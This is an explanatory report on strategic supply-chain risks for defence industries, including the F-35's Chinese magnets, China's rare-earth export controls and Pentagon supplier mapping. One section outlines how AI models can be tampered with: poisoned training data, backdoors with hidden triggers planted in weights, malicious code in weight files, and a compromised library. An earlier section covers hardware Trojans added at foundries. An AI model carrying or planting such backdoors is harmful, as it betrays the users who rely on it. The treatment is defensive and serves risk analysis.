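# Foreign components and tampered AI models as strategic risks for defence industries

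## How defence industries come to depend on foreign parts and AI models

A country's defence industrial base consists of the companies that make weapons and other military goods, together with all their suppliers, down to the producers of raw materials. Many of those suppliers are foreign, and many sell mainly to civilian customers. Fighter aircraft and guided missiles contain chips, magnets and batteries from firms that the armed forces neither own nor supervise, and armed forces now also use AI models trained by outside companies. Buying from outside firms is usually cheaper than making everything at home, and it is often the only way to get the best technology. But a foreign supplier, or the government with authority over it, can stop deliveries, hide something in the product, or keep control of it after delivery.

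### The tiers of the defence industrial base

The company that sells a finished weapon to the military is the prime contractor. Its direct suppliers form the first tier, their suppliers the second, and so on down to mines and chemical works. In the United States, five prime contractors (Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman) receive about a third of the Pentagon's domestic contract spending, according to *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Nicastro, 2024), a briefing for members of Congress. Behind them are more than 200,000 suppliers, according to a Pentagon estimate cited in *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. *The Invisible Industrial Base* (2026), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the average chain has five or six tiers, counting the prime contractor as one, and that prime contractors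 generally know little about firms beyond their direct suppliers.

Military demand dominates only the top of this structure. According to the White House's *Strengthening the United States' Defense Industrial Base* (2026), the US government is in effect the sole buyer of American weapons, since it also regulates their sale abroad, and 60 per cent of Pentagon spending on major weapon systems goes to pure defence specialists. Further down, firms that make memory chips or battery cells sell mostly to phone and car makers. The Pentagon is a small and awkward customer for these firms because it orders in low volumes, leaves long gaps between orders and asks for custom designs. By its own assessment, these practices make it unattractive, "especially for smaller businesses".

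The Pentagon and NASA bought all the integrated circuits produced in 1961 and 1962, and still bought 72 per cent of them in 1965, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). Civilian demand then grew much faster, and military buyers lost their influence over the direction of the technology during the 1970s. By 2023 the world chip market was worth $526.8 billion. Defence and aerospace accounted for between $6.84 billion and $25 billion of that, or roughly 1 to 5 per cent, according to estimates in ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge*. With such a small share, defence buyers have little influence over where the industry builds its factories.

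Lower-tier firms also choose their own parts. According to *A National Strategy to Ensure Greater Use of Trusted Commercial Electronics*, a commentary in the trade publication Defense Daily, these firms work under constant cost and schedule pressure and take whatever commercial electronics are available and affordable, often Asian and particularly Chinese ones. Chinese parts can therefore enter a weapon even if nobody at the top of the supply chain decides to buy from China. Chinese magnets, for example, reached the American F-35 fighter without the Pentagon noticing.

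Ordinary trade figures miss much of an industry's dependence on foreign parts because they record only the last border each part crossed. *European Defence Readiness* (2025) therefore measures the European defence industry's reliance on foreign inputs with the Leontief inverse, a method from input-output economics that adds up what the industry buys abroad, what its suppliers buy abroad to serve it, and so on down the supply chain. A Chinese magnet inside a German motor then counts as a Chinese input, although the customs record shows only a purchase from Germany.

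### Denial, tampering and supplier control

Denial means that a supplier or its government stops or rations supply. In 2024, for example, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two elements critical for military electronics. Tampering is a deliberate hidden change to a component or an AI model that serves someone other than its user. An employee of a chip factory could swap one circuit element for another before production starts. Supplier control is the power a supplier keeps over a product after delivery, through updates, spare parts, licences or terms of use. A software company can end its support for a customer in the middle of a conflict. The supplier can also be domestic, as the Pentagon's dispute with the American AI company Anthropic showed.

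Even a friendly country can deny supplies to others if it runs short itself. Tampering requires secrecy and access, so it suggests a hostile state or a bribed insider. Supplier control is usually stated openly in a contract that the buyer has signed. Governments and companies also have different powers, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) sets out. A government can restrict exports, screen investments or impose sanctions, while a company decides whom to serve first when capacity is short, what its licences permit and which customers it will support.

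### Making a chip

Engineers design a chip with specialised software that turns a description of what the chip should do into a layout, a digital drawing of every transistor and wire. They often buy ready-made circuit blocks from other firms. A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds the circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Workers cut the wafer into dies, test them, and package each one in a casing that connects it to the device around it. Many plants specialise in one stage, so unfinished chips often cross borders between them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) explains. The American share of world fabrication capacity fell from around 37 per cent in 1990 to about 10 per cent in 2022. The Pentagon estimates that 88 per cent of all microelectronics production and 98 per cent of assembly, packaging and testing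 take place overseas, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and China.

Most design firms no longer own an advanced fab because they cannot afford one, so they send their layouts to a foundry, a fab that makes chips for other companies. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could tamper with a layout by intercepting the file on its way to the foundry, breaking into the foundry's file storage, or working there. One person with access to the files is enough, since the other staff would manufacture the altered design in good faith. The chip would then contain a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit or function that no software update can remove.

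Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design had not been tampered with when it left the design house. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) covers the earlier design stage, where the design software itself draws on many third-party components. A malicious component, or a malicious block from an outside vendor, could add a hidden test port that gives access to the chip's internal state. A government can disrupt the supply chain more simply by withholding machines, materials or design software.

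### Making an AI model

An AI model starts from data, such as text from the public web for a language model or labelled photographs for a system that recognises vehicles. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, until its outputs fit the data. Another organisation may then train the model further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a particular task. Deployment means running the finished model, on a server or on board a drone, and connecting it to other software. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access over a network, while others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI.

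An outsider can interfere at every step of the AI supply chain. Guidance issued by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) with American, British, Japanese and other agencies covers the risks by component. In data poisoning, someone plants material in the training data to change what the model learns. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how an attacker who controls part of the hosting of a web-scale dataset can feed such material into the training process at any time. After training, someone with access to the weights can alter them directly, for instance to add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The file that carries the weights may also contain malicious code that runs when a user opens it. Attackers can also target the software libraries around the model. In 2024 an attacker compromised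 a published AI library, and its users unknowingly installed a cryptocurrency miner.

Buyers of finished AI products see little of the training data, the weights or the services that update them. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, part of the annual defence authorisation act, the US Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to set a policy against threats including model tampering and supply chain attacks.

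How a buyer gets a model affects which risk is greatest. The provider of a hosted model can switch it off or change it at any time. Once the buyer has downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them, but they still contain whatever their maker put into them.

### When a dependence is dangerous

Most foreign parts pose no strategic problem, because the buyer could soon get them elsewhere. The risk lies in chokepoints, which are stages of production with so few suppliers that buyers cannot quickly switch. Chokepoints tend to be far from the finished product. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures every layer of the AI supply chain on one index and finds that concentration rises upstream from the models. Chokepoints can also be domestic. More competition among American makers of solid rocket motors, for example, does not remove their shared dependence on ammonium perchlorate. Several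 companies make or plan to make the motors, but as recently as 2020 only one domestic source was certified to supply the chemical, CNAS notes.

Replacing foreign parts takes time even when money is plentiful. *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (Kancs, 2026) notes that a substitute for a military component may require redesign and lengthy qualification, the testing that shows it is fit for use. The United States needed years to expand its output of artillery shells after funding arrived, because explosives, equipment and trained workers were all in short supply. *The US Is Not Built for War or Peace* (2026), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, says "the binding constraint was time, not money." Chip factories take even longer to build. The memory chip maker Micron has moved the opening of its first planned factory in Clay, New York, from 2028 to the third quarter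 of 2030.

How much a delay hurts depends on stocks. Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, compared two quantities in a three-year project with the carmaker Ford. "Time to recover" is how long a disrupted supplier needs to return to full function. "Time to survive" is how long the buyer can carry on without losing output. If a foreign government has cut off a supply for good, the time to recover becomes the time it takes to open a new source. Suppose a missile plant holds 90 days' stock of a magnet, and a new source takes 540 days to open:

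stoppage = time to recover − time to survive = 540 − 90 = 450 days

A planner can use the same subtraction to compare remedies. To avoid the stoppage by stockpiling alone, the plant would need six times its present stock. If it could open the new source in 270 days, production would stop for 180. If it doubled its output because of a war, the stock would last only 45 days and the stoppage would grow to 495. If deliveries were rationed to half the usual amount instead of cut off, deliveries and stock together would cover 360 of the 540 days, and the plant would lose 180 days' worth of output. A day of warning helps as much as a day of stock if the plant uses it to work on a new source, and starting that work 450 days before the cut-off would prevent the stoppage.

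Real supply networks are more complicated, and Ford's model had to work out how the company would best reroute parts and idle plants after each disruption. Of 4,534 supplier sites, 2,773 could fail without affecting output, while the failure of any of 408 others would cause very high losses. Many suppliers had a time to survive of less than a week. Some of the largest exposures came from parts on which Ford spent relatively little, so spending is a poor guide to risk. Simchi-Levi and colleagues also warn that suppliers may underestimate their own recovery times. The calculation does not help with tampering, because stockpiling altered chips does not make them safer.

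### Economic security measures

Governments have a fairly standard set of tools for reducing harmful dependence.

| Measure | Purpose | Example or typical form |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing ban | Move contractors away from suppliers in rival states | US law bars the Pentagon from buying certain sensitive materials from Russia, Iran, China or North Korea (Nicastro) |
| Subsidy, loan or state shareholding | Open a new source, or keep one alive | The Pentagon lent $150 million to the rare earth producer MP Materials and took a $400 million stake (White House) |
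| Stockpile | Keep production going during a cut-off | The US National Defense Stockpile has regularly held about 50 materials (GAO) |
| Investment screening | Prevent a rival from buying its way into a supplier | Government review of foreign takeovers |
| Export control | Keep technology from a rival, or put pressure on it | Licences for sales of advanced processors and chipmaking machines |
| Allied sourcing | Spread production across friendly countries | The Pentagon funded two Canadian companies in 2024 to strengthen cobalt and graphite supply (GAO) |
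| Bill of materials | Reveal what a product contains and who made it | Cyber agencies advise buyers of AI to require a list that includes sources of training data (Australian Cyber Security Centre) |

Stockpiles lengthen the time to survive as soon as they are full, while subsidies shorten the time to recover only after the new plant is built. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. GAO reported in August 2026 that, by April, the government had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.5 billion it had awarded in direct funding, and that some projects had fallen behind schedule.

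A sourcing ban alone changes neither time. The buyer's own government sets an earlier cut-off date and hopes that contractors will have found another source by then. Often no domestic source exists. Over half of the 99 materials that the Pentagon listed as in shortfall in fiscal year 2023 had no domestic manufacturer. Bans therefore usually come with waivers, which are official permissions to buy what the rule otherwise forbids.

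### The case for buying abroad

Foreign suppliers lower costs and widen the choice of technology, as GAO acknowledges despite its warnings about them. The European Union's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) calls complete self-sufficiency impossible in today's defence market. The British firm BAE Systems buys from more than 20,000 suppliers around the world each year. A state that insists on national suppliers pays more and may lose access to the most effective equipment, which is also a military risk. No country has the whole chip supply chain within its borders. Taiwan's foundries rely on foreign machines and software, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, relies on its own network of specialised suppliers.

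Shared production also ties allies together. Seven partner nations contribute to the development, production and upkeep of the F-35, and for some purposes American law treats firms in Canada, Britain and Australia as domestic sources. Kancs builds this into a definition of effective supply:

effective supply = domestic supply + A × foreign supply

Here A is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how reliably foreign supply will arrive. If a country can make 40 missiles a month and its allies could deliver 60 more, it has 100 a month with full access (A = 1), 70 when A is one half, and 40 if it refuses to buy abroad.

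A may fall just when the missiles are most needed, because allies facing the same war want the same ones. Kancs ran stress tests on 28 European members of NATO, scoring each country's economic and industrial capacity to sustain its forces. A combination of shocks, including reduced outside support, lowered the average score from 0.610 to 0.491. Kancs assumed the size of those shocks, so the result indicates where countries are vulnerable but does not predict how much capacity they would lose in a crisis.

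Producing at home would not remove the danger, as the single American source of ammonium perchlorate showed. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* proposes a standard for digital sovereignty that is more useful than self-sufficiency, namely the practical ability to change suppliers, audit systems and keep essential services running during a disruption. A country that imports a great deal can still meet this standard if it can switch away from any one supplier before its stocks run out.

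## Chinese magnets in the F-35 and what the Pentagon cannot see

In August 2022 the Pentagon learned that every F-35 delivered up to then, more than 825 aircraft, contained a magnet made with a samarium-cobalt alloy from China. American law forbids the Pentagon to buy such alloys from China. A company in the United States had magnetised the alloy. The magnet is in the lubrication pump of the turbomachine, a device made by the American firm Honeywell that supplies power for starting the main engine, for ground maintenance and for emergencies. *F-35s all contain banned China-made alloy, Pentagon says* (Capaccio, 2022) reported that the aircraft had carried the part since 2003.

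According to an industry timeline in Defense Daily's *GAO Finds DoD Has Not Identified Lower-Tier Suppliers*, a third-tier supplier of the pumps told Honeywell that a fifth-tier supplier had been using Chinese alloy in its magnets. Honeywell then told Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor. On 19 August the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors for the Pentagon, told the F-35 programme office.

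The Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s on 31 August, according to Breaking Defense (2022). Lockheed Martin kept assembling them at the normal rate, as Aviation Week's *Revelation of Chinese Magnet Supplier Triggers F-35 Delivery Crisis* noted, and 18 aircraft waited for delivery. On 8 October the Pentagon's head of acquisition, William LaPlante, signed a national security waiver for 126 aircraft, the last due a year later. By then Honeywell had dropped the alloy's supplier and found an American source that would start production in November, Defense Daily reported. The programme office did not plan to replace the magnets in aircraft already delivered, a refit that could have been slow and costly.

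The risk here was that China could cut off the supply. The programme office found no technical flaw or security threat, and a magnet cannot send data or receive commands from abroad. But neither Lockheed Martin nor the Pentagon knew that they depended on a Chinese source, so if China had stopped selling the alloy, the first warning might have been a shortage of pumps. The damage would probably have been limited in this case, since Honeywell expected to switch suppliers within about three months.

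The Pentagon already knew that Chinese magnets were getting into its weapons, but this did not lead anyone to the pump. About ten years earlier, it had allowed Honeywell to use them in other F-35 components to avoid further delays to a late and expensive programme. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scourge of the Red Magnets* lists similar waivers for the F-35's radar, the B-1B bomber, F-16s built for export and the SM-3 IIA missile.

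GAO's July 2025 audit, the main public account of the Pentagon's blind spots, gives different dates. According to its main text, Lockheed Martin disclosed Chinese magnets in 2023 and 2024, after which the Pentagon paused manufacturing for several months and issued two waivers. A footnote dates a disclosure to 2022 and a waiver to 2023. The government's fiscal year 2023 began on 1 October 2022, a week before LaPlante signed the waiver, so GAO's first case is probably the one the press covered in 2022.

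The length of the stoppages is less certain. A Pentagon official told GAO that production and payments to the contractor stopped for six months in both 2023 and 2024. The 2022 pause lasted 38 days and affected only deliveries. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) reports that 91 per cent of the aircraft Lockheed Martin delivered in 2023 were late, and attributes this to parts shortages, manufacturing defects, delayed computer upgrades and a pause after a crash. It does not mention the magnets as a cause, and it says Lockheed Martin was still building at the contracted rate. The six-month figure is therefore doubtful, at least for 2023.

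### Robots on the assembly line

Pentagon officials discovered another Chinese link when they visited the F-35 assembly line in Fort Worth, Texas, and saw Chinese-made robotic arms from a German manufacturer that now has a Chinese owner. The Pentagon investigated and concluded that the arms had not affected the aircraft's safety or quality, but it did find cybersecurity concerns. Lockheed Martin told GAO that it had disconnected the robots from the internet.

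The robot arms raise the risks of tampering and supplier control. The maker of a networked robot may be able to change its software after delivery, and an intruder could use the connection to collect data about the work. The aircraft's bill of materials would not reveal these risks, because the robots stay in the factory. Checking a supplier's nationality once is not enough, since a German firm can become Chinese-owned without moving its plant or changing its name.

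### Why the records show an American aircraft

The federal government's main procurement database has two fields on where goods come from. One records whether a manufactured product was made inside or outside the United States, and the other records a single country of origin. GAO found that for fiscal years 2020 to 2024, the database listed the United States as the place of manufacture for about 95 per cent of Pentagon spending on goods and as the country of origin for about 96 per cent.

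Both figures describe finished products. The fields exist to show compliance with laws such as the Buy American Act, which generally treats a product made in the United States as domestic if American components account for more than a set share of its component costs. That share is 65 per cent for deliveries from 2024 to 2028 and rises to 75 per cent in 2029. Suppose a firm in Ohio builds a custom military radio from $1,000 worth of components, $340 of them Chinese. The American share is 66 per cent, so the database lists the radio as American and does not record the Chinese parts. Ordinary commercial products made in the United States generally count as domestic whatever the American share of their component costs.

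The database lists the United States as the country of origin for 114 of 115 active F-35 contracts. A magnet is worth so little compared with a fighter that it could hardly change that listing. The database has no information on Lockheed Martin's subcontracts, and it also labels nearly all the microcircuits the Pentagon buys as American. Pentagon officials accept that they cannot use it to find out where components come from.

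For decades the Pentagon left that task to its contractors. In a February 2022 report quoted by Defense Daily, it acknowledged that they too have a limited view of the lower tiers. An average American aerospace company has about 200 first-tier suppliers and more than 12,000 in the next two tiers. In 2022 LaPlante told reporters about a chief executive who thought the company had 300 suppliers but found, after a proper count, that it probably had 3,000.

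### Mapping the suppliers

In 2020 the Pentagon began building a tool called SCREEn (Supply Chain Risk Evaluation Environment) to trace the suppliers of the F-35's microelectronics and propulsion. It later aimed to cover all of the aircraft's roughly 40,000 parts. By April 2025 SCREEn held the country of origin for the first- and second-tier suppliers of 30,000 parts, but the magnet maker was in the fifth tier. Officials estimated that they had such information for fewer than 10 per cent of all the companies that supply components and raw materials for those parts.

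The F-35 office used SCREEn to check alternative suppliers after Lockheed Martin reported the magnets, but officials told GAO that they had not yet used it to find foreign dependence in advance. They plan to extend it to the Patriot missile system and three other weapons.

A broader effort, DIBMAP (Defense Industrial Base Modeling and Analysis Project), started in February 2023 with 110 weapon programmes and grew to cover 732 weapon systems and programmes. It gathers data mainly on prime contractors and their first two tiers of suppliers. At that depth, it generally found no foreign dependence that officials did not already know about. For the MQ-9 Reaper drone, DIBMAP traced three tiers of suppliers and found them mostly in the United States, with some in Europe. A separate, deeper study of the drone found Chinese companies further down the supply chain. By March 2025, the Pentagon had paused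 DIBMAP's development while it decided what to do next.

The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts and supplies for the armed forces, hired a firm to survey 63 suppliers of aviation parts, clothing and textiles, and parts for land and sea equipment. Of these, 37 agreed to take part, 22 refused or did not reply, and four were still deciding. Only five had given complete answers when GAO reported. Agency officials concluded that the analysis had no value with so few responses.

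Commercial mapping tools infer who sells to whom from company filings, shipping documents, press releases and similar sources, so they do not depend on suppliers' cooperation. One such tool alerted a weapons programme to new leadership at a company with suspected ties to a foreign supplier, the kind of change that a one-off check misses. But when the Air Force assessed three commercial tools in 2024, it found that their supply chain maps were only 60 to 70 per cent accurate. The tools reported risks that did not exist and failed to identify some suppliers.

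Errors of that size add up quickly along a chain. GAO does not break the accuracy figure down by link, but suppose a tool has a 65 per cent chance of identifying each link correctly and that its errors are independent of one another. For a chain of three links:

chance that the whole chain is right = 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 27 per cent

Five links separate Lockheed Martin from a fifth-tier supplier, and for a chain of that length the chance is about 12 per cent.

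| Accuracy per link | All three links right | All five links right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 8% |
| 65% | 27% | 12% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% |

Real errors probably cluster around secretive firms rather than occurring independently, because a company that publishes little is hard to connect to its customers or suppliers. Clustering would leave more chains entirely correct than the table indicates, but the errors would be concentrated where a hidden Chinese source is hardest to find. Investigators can still use an imperfect map for leads to check, but it is a weak basis for declaring a weapon free of Chinese parts or cancelling a contract.

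The same caution applies to figures that vendors publish. Altana, a New York company that analyses supply chains with AI, told Defense Daily that nearly four in ten imports by the American defence industry are exposed to Chinese or Russian suppliers at the third tier or beyond. The figure is plausible, but Altana sells the kind of analysis it recommends as the remedy.

### Should contracts compel disclosure?

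When GAO reported, the Pentagon had not required its prime contractors to provide the country of origin of parts from lower-tier suppliers. It had also ruled out changing contracts to collect data for DIBMAP. The Army has a stronger legal position on ammunition because it develops the designs and owns the data rights. It therefore knows far more about these suppliers, and it has identified several Chinese sources in the supply chain for 155 mm shells.

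Officials disagree about what a general requirement would cost. Some told GAO that the information is readily available in the software suppliers use to track stock and reorder parts, and that private companies already get it from their lower-tier suppliers by demanding it. Other officials and industry representatives expect large cost increases, particularly if the Pentagon asks for the information after signing a contract. They would limit the requirement to critical components or to programmes at an early stage. The Defense Business Board, which advises the Pentagon on management, likewise proposed in January 2025 to start with new contracts and high-risk items. This would keep the cost down, but the supply chains of many weapons already in production would stay unmapped for years.

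An executive order of July 2026 goes much further. It requires the Pentagon to write rules that make contractors list everything in their products, back to the raw materials. The order does not settle who pays for this. Under fixed-price contracts, the contractor generally bears such costs, according to the lawyers Sopcisak, Leibham and colleagues (2026) in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Defense Supply Chains, Critical Materials*.

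Trade secrets are another obstacle. A customer that learns who a company's suppliers are can bypass the company and buy from them directly, and some of the firms that declined the Defense Logistics Agency's survey were unwilling to share proprietary information. One official suggested that suppliers report directly to the Pentagon instead of to the prime contractor. That would keep the list from the customer most likely to exploit it, but suppliers would still have to trust the Pentagon and its support contractors with the data.

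The hardest objection to answer is that companies can be penalised for disclosure. A company that reports a Chinese part may face a halt in production or payment while the Pentagon investigates, and the lower-tier firm responsible may lose its customer, as the magnet alloy supplier did. A company that never looks avoids these consequences unless someone else finds the part. A contract clause makes silence a breach, but it does little to change this incentive if the Pentagon cannot check what companies report.

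Congress has tried to make disclosure less risky for contractors. Section 833 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 makes them eligible for waivers if they promptly report forbidden items in their supply chains, according to *FY26 NDAA*, a guide by the law firm Taft. The version of the guide on Mondaq adds that the contractor must also carry out a plan to correct the problem and show that it did not break the rule wilfully or knowingly. This protects a company that reports a problem as soon as it discovers it, but offers less to one that has known for years, which still has a reason to keep quiet. A waiver for the prime contractor also does not guarantee that a small supplier will keep its business.

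A contract clause also has a practical limit. The Pentagon has a contract with Lockheed Martin but not with the magnet maker, so each company would have to pass the requirement on to its own suppliers, many of which sell mainly to civilian customers who don't ask for such information. If nine in ten firms complied at each of five tiers, the Pentagon would get complete answers for about 59 per cent of supply chains, which would still be a great improvement on five replies from 63 companies.

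When GAO finished its audit, nobody had measured the requirement's costs or the likely response to it, so GAO recommended that the Pentagon find out, for instance by testing the requirement in some contracts. GAO also asked the Pentagon to set resources, priorities and deadlines for sharing supply chain data across the department, and to make one organisation responsible for adopting the commercial practices that the Defense Business Board had identified. The Pentagon agreed to all three recommendations.

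In January 2026 the Pentagon told GAO that a new Supply Chain Risk Management Integration Cell would take on the work, which it expected to finish by June. On the contract question, the cell was to report on what data vendors should submit and on faster ways to accept material with a flagged foreign origin, which could shorten the stoppages that suppliers fear. In July 2026 GAO still listed all three recommendations as open and had recorded no progress since the Pentagon's January replies.

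## China's export controls on rare earths and the American ban on Chinese materials

In 2022, when Chinese exporters could still sell such alloys without a licence, Honeywell needed only about three months to replace the Chinese alloy in the F-35's pump. Since April 2025 exporters have needed a licence to export samarium, the rare earth in that alloy. From 1 January 2027 American law will also forbid the Pentagon to buy magnets containing rare earths mined or refined in China, even if the magnets come from an ally. Both governments are restricting the same trade, and weapons makers have few other suppliers.

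### From mine to magnet

A permanent magnet holds its field without electricity, so a motor built around one can be small, light and powerful. These motors move the fins that steer a guided missile, and permanent magnets also focus the electron beam in the amplifier tubes of some radars. The most common high-performance type is an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron. It loses strength when hot, so manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium for high-temperature uses. Samarium-cobalt magnets are weaker at room temperature but keep working at temperatures that would ruin the neodymium type.

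Neodymium, dysprosium, terbium and samarium are rare earths, a group of 17 metals that occur together in the same ores. Separating them is harder than mining them, because they are so alike chemically that a refinery has to pass the dissolved ore through hundreds of tanks of solvent, each of which separates them slightly further. Another plant turns the refined oxides into metal. A magnet maker then melts the metal into an alloy, grinds it to powder, presses and bakes the powder into shape, and magnetises it. China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90 per cent of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China made 300,000 tons of magnets in 2024. MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine in California, expected to be making 1,000 tons a year by late 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *Pentagon Has Less Than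 Two Years to Wean Off Chinese Rare Earths*.

Each stage needs the output of the one before, so the weakest stage limits what a country can make without imports:

independent output = the smallest of mining, refining, metal-making and magnet-making capacity

Suppose a country mines enough ore for 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, refines enough for 4,000, makes enough metal for 1,000 and has magnet plants that can produce 5,000. It can make only 1,000 tonnes of magnets on its own, and doubling the mine's output would not increase that amount.

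The American expansion is vulnerable to the same problem. *Pentagon plans for sabotage on US soil* (Lin, 2026) reports that US demand for the most common type of rare earth magnet was roughly 48,000 tonnes in 2025, while domestic sources supplied 300 tonnes. American companies are on track to have capacity for about 5,000 tonnes by the end of 2026, but they can use it only if suppliers outside China can deliver the metal.

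### Four controls in three years

China's controls began in August 2023, when it started requiring licences to export gallium, which is used in radar chips, and germanium, which is used in infrared lenses. A stricter notice followed in 2024, though its two clauses no longer have the same status. The first banned exports of dual-use items, meaning civilian goods with military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. The second generally prohibited sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to anyone in the United States, and imposed closer checks on who would use Chinese graphite and for what. Restrictions on antimony can affect older weapons too. The Deep Dive cites an estimate by the Washington think tank CSIS that nearly all of the antimony in key platforms such as the F-16 fighter and the Minuteman III nuclear missile passes through Chinese processing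 at some stage.

In April 2025, as trade tensions with Washington rose, China extended its export controls to seven rare earths, including samarium, dysprosium and terbium, by requiring case-by-case licences. This was not a ban, but in May Ford idled its Chicago factory for a week because rare earths had run short.

In October 2025 China announced rules that added five more rare earths and some processing technology and equipment to its export controls. For the first time, the rules also covered goods made in other countries from Chinese rare earths. *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025) called them China's most stringent yet, because they restricted products with even trace Chinese content. A German company could have needed Beijing's permission to export a motor because of a few grams of dysprosium in its magnets. Global Rift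 points out that the United States has long applied the same kind of rule to semiconductors.

President Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff from 1 November and export controls on critical software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Looking to Buy $1 Billion in Critical Minerals, FT Says* (2025). After Trump and President Xi Jinping met, China suspended both the October rules and the second clause of the 2024 notice for a year.

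Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, and China extended each by two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that on 9 November, a day before the October rules were due to take effect, China postponed them until 10 January 2027, preserving part of the deal between the two presidents. The two governments were still negotiating a broader trade agreement, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). On 24 November China extended the other suspension to 27 January. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the trade researcher Zhou Mi presented this as a sign of goodwill. It may be, but two months of assured supply is too short for a company to plan a factory around.

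| Chinese control | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | 2024 | In force (Global Times) |
| General ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 (Global Times) |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | April 2025 | In force (Global Rift) |
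| Controls on five more rare earths, processing technology and some foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 (Global Rift) |

The suspensions do little for weapons makers, because China has kept its ban on exports to American military users and still requires licences for the elements needed in heat-resistant magnets.

### How licences ration supply

Under a licensing system, officials can limit supply without announcing a ban. An exporter applies for a licence, stating the customer and the intended use. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it, approve a smaller quantity or leave the application unanswered. Foreign governments cannot easily tell a deliberate delay from slow processing, so it is difficult for them to prove that China has broken a promise.

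Chinese officials can also choose which products to let through. In December 2025, more than a dozen consumers, producers, government officials and trade experts said in Bloomberg Government's *US Rare Earth Buyers Still See China Curbs Despite Trump Deal* (2025) that China had increased its deliveries of finished magnets, but American companies still could not get the inputs to make their own. They spoke anonymously, and some of them would gain from American subsidies, but their account fits a later Chinese decision. *Companies at core of US push to break China's rare-earth grip* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Beijing added both MP Materials and its American competitor USA Rare Earth to its export control list in the summer of 2026.

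This way of rationing suits a government that wants to keep its customers dependent. Car makers and arms manufacturers get their magnets and have little reason to complain, while the new American magnet plants, which could one day replace Chinese suppliers, run short of material. Because these plants cannot get started, recovering from a cut-off would still take a long time. Even finished goods were not freely available, however. On 6 November 2026, US officials were still reporting that American companies struggled to get enough rare earths, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pressed China's vice premier that day to carry out Beijing's commitments in full.

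Delay can do damage even if China eventually approves every application. Suppose a factory holds 90 days' stock of dysprosium and its licences begin to take 60 days longer than before. Deliveries stop for 60 days and then resume at the old rate. The factory never stops work, but its stock has fallen to 30 days and will stay there unless it can buy more than it uses. Now suppose that the licences arrive on time but cover only 80 per cent of what the factory needs:

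time until the stock runs out = 90 days ÷ 0.20 = 450 days

In both cases the factory would face a later cut-off with less protection than it had at the start.

Rationing has drawbacks for China too, because every shortage gives its customers a reason to finance other suppliers. Much of the American spending on minerals followed the controls of 2025. But refineries and magnet plants take years to build, and officials in Beijing can relax the licences whenever a rival project looks close to success.

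### The American ban and its waivers

The American ban is older than any of these controls. A 2018 law, now in the U.S. Code's *Acquisition of sensitive materials from non-allied foreign nations*, forbids the Pentagon from buying certain materials "melted or produced" in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It applies to subcontractors at every tier. *Executive Order Tightens Covered Materials Waivers*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, lists the materials as samarium-cobalt and neodymium magnets, molybdenum, and certain forms of tungsten and tantalum. The ban will extend to gallium and germanium on 18 December 2027.

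Because the ban covered only material "melted or produced" in the four countries, a Japanese company could legally buy neodymium mined and refined in China, melt it with iron and boron in Japan, and sell the magnet to an American missile maker. The ban therefore did not cover refining, the stage where China's hold on the market is strongest. From 1 January 2027 the law also covers material "mined, refined, separated" in the four countries. For neodymium magnets, the Pentagon's procurement rules count every step from the mining of the neodymium, iron and boron to the finished product.

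Contractors have had a long time to prepare. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2023) would have closed the gap on 1 January 2026, but Congress then delayed the deadline to 1 January 2027, and the final rule in the Federal Register adopted that date. Most commenters strongly supported the rule.

The law has several exceptions, including small purchases, recycled material, some ordinary commercial products and some electronic devices. The Pentagon can also grant a waiver when a contractor cannot get compliant material in time at a reasonable price, or for national security reasons, as it did for the F-35 magnets in 2022.

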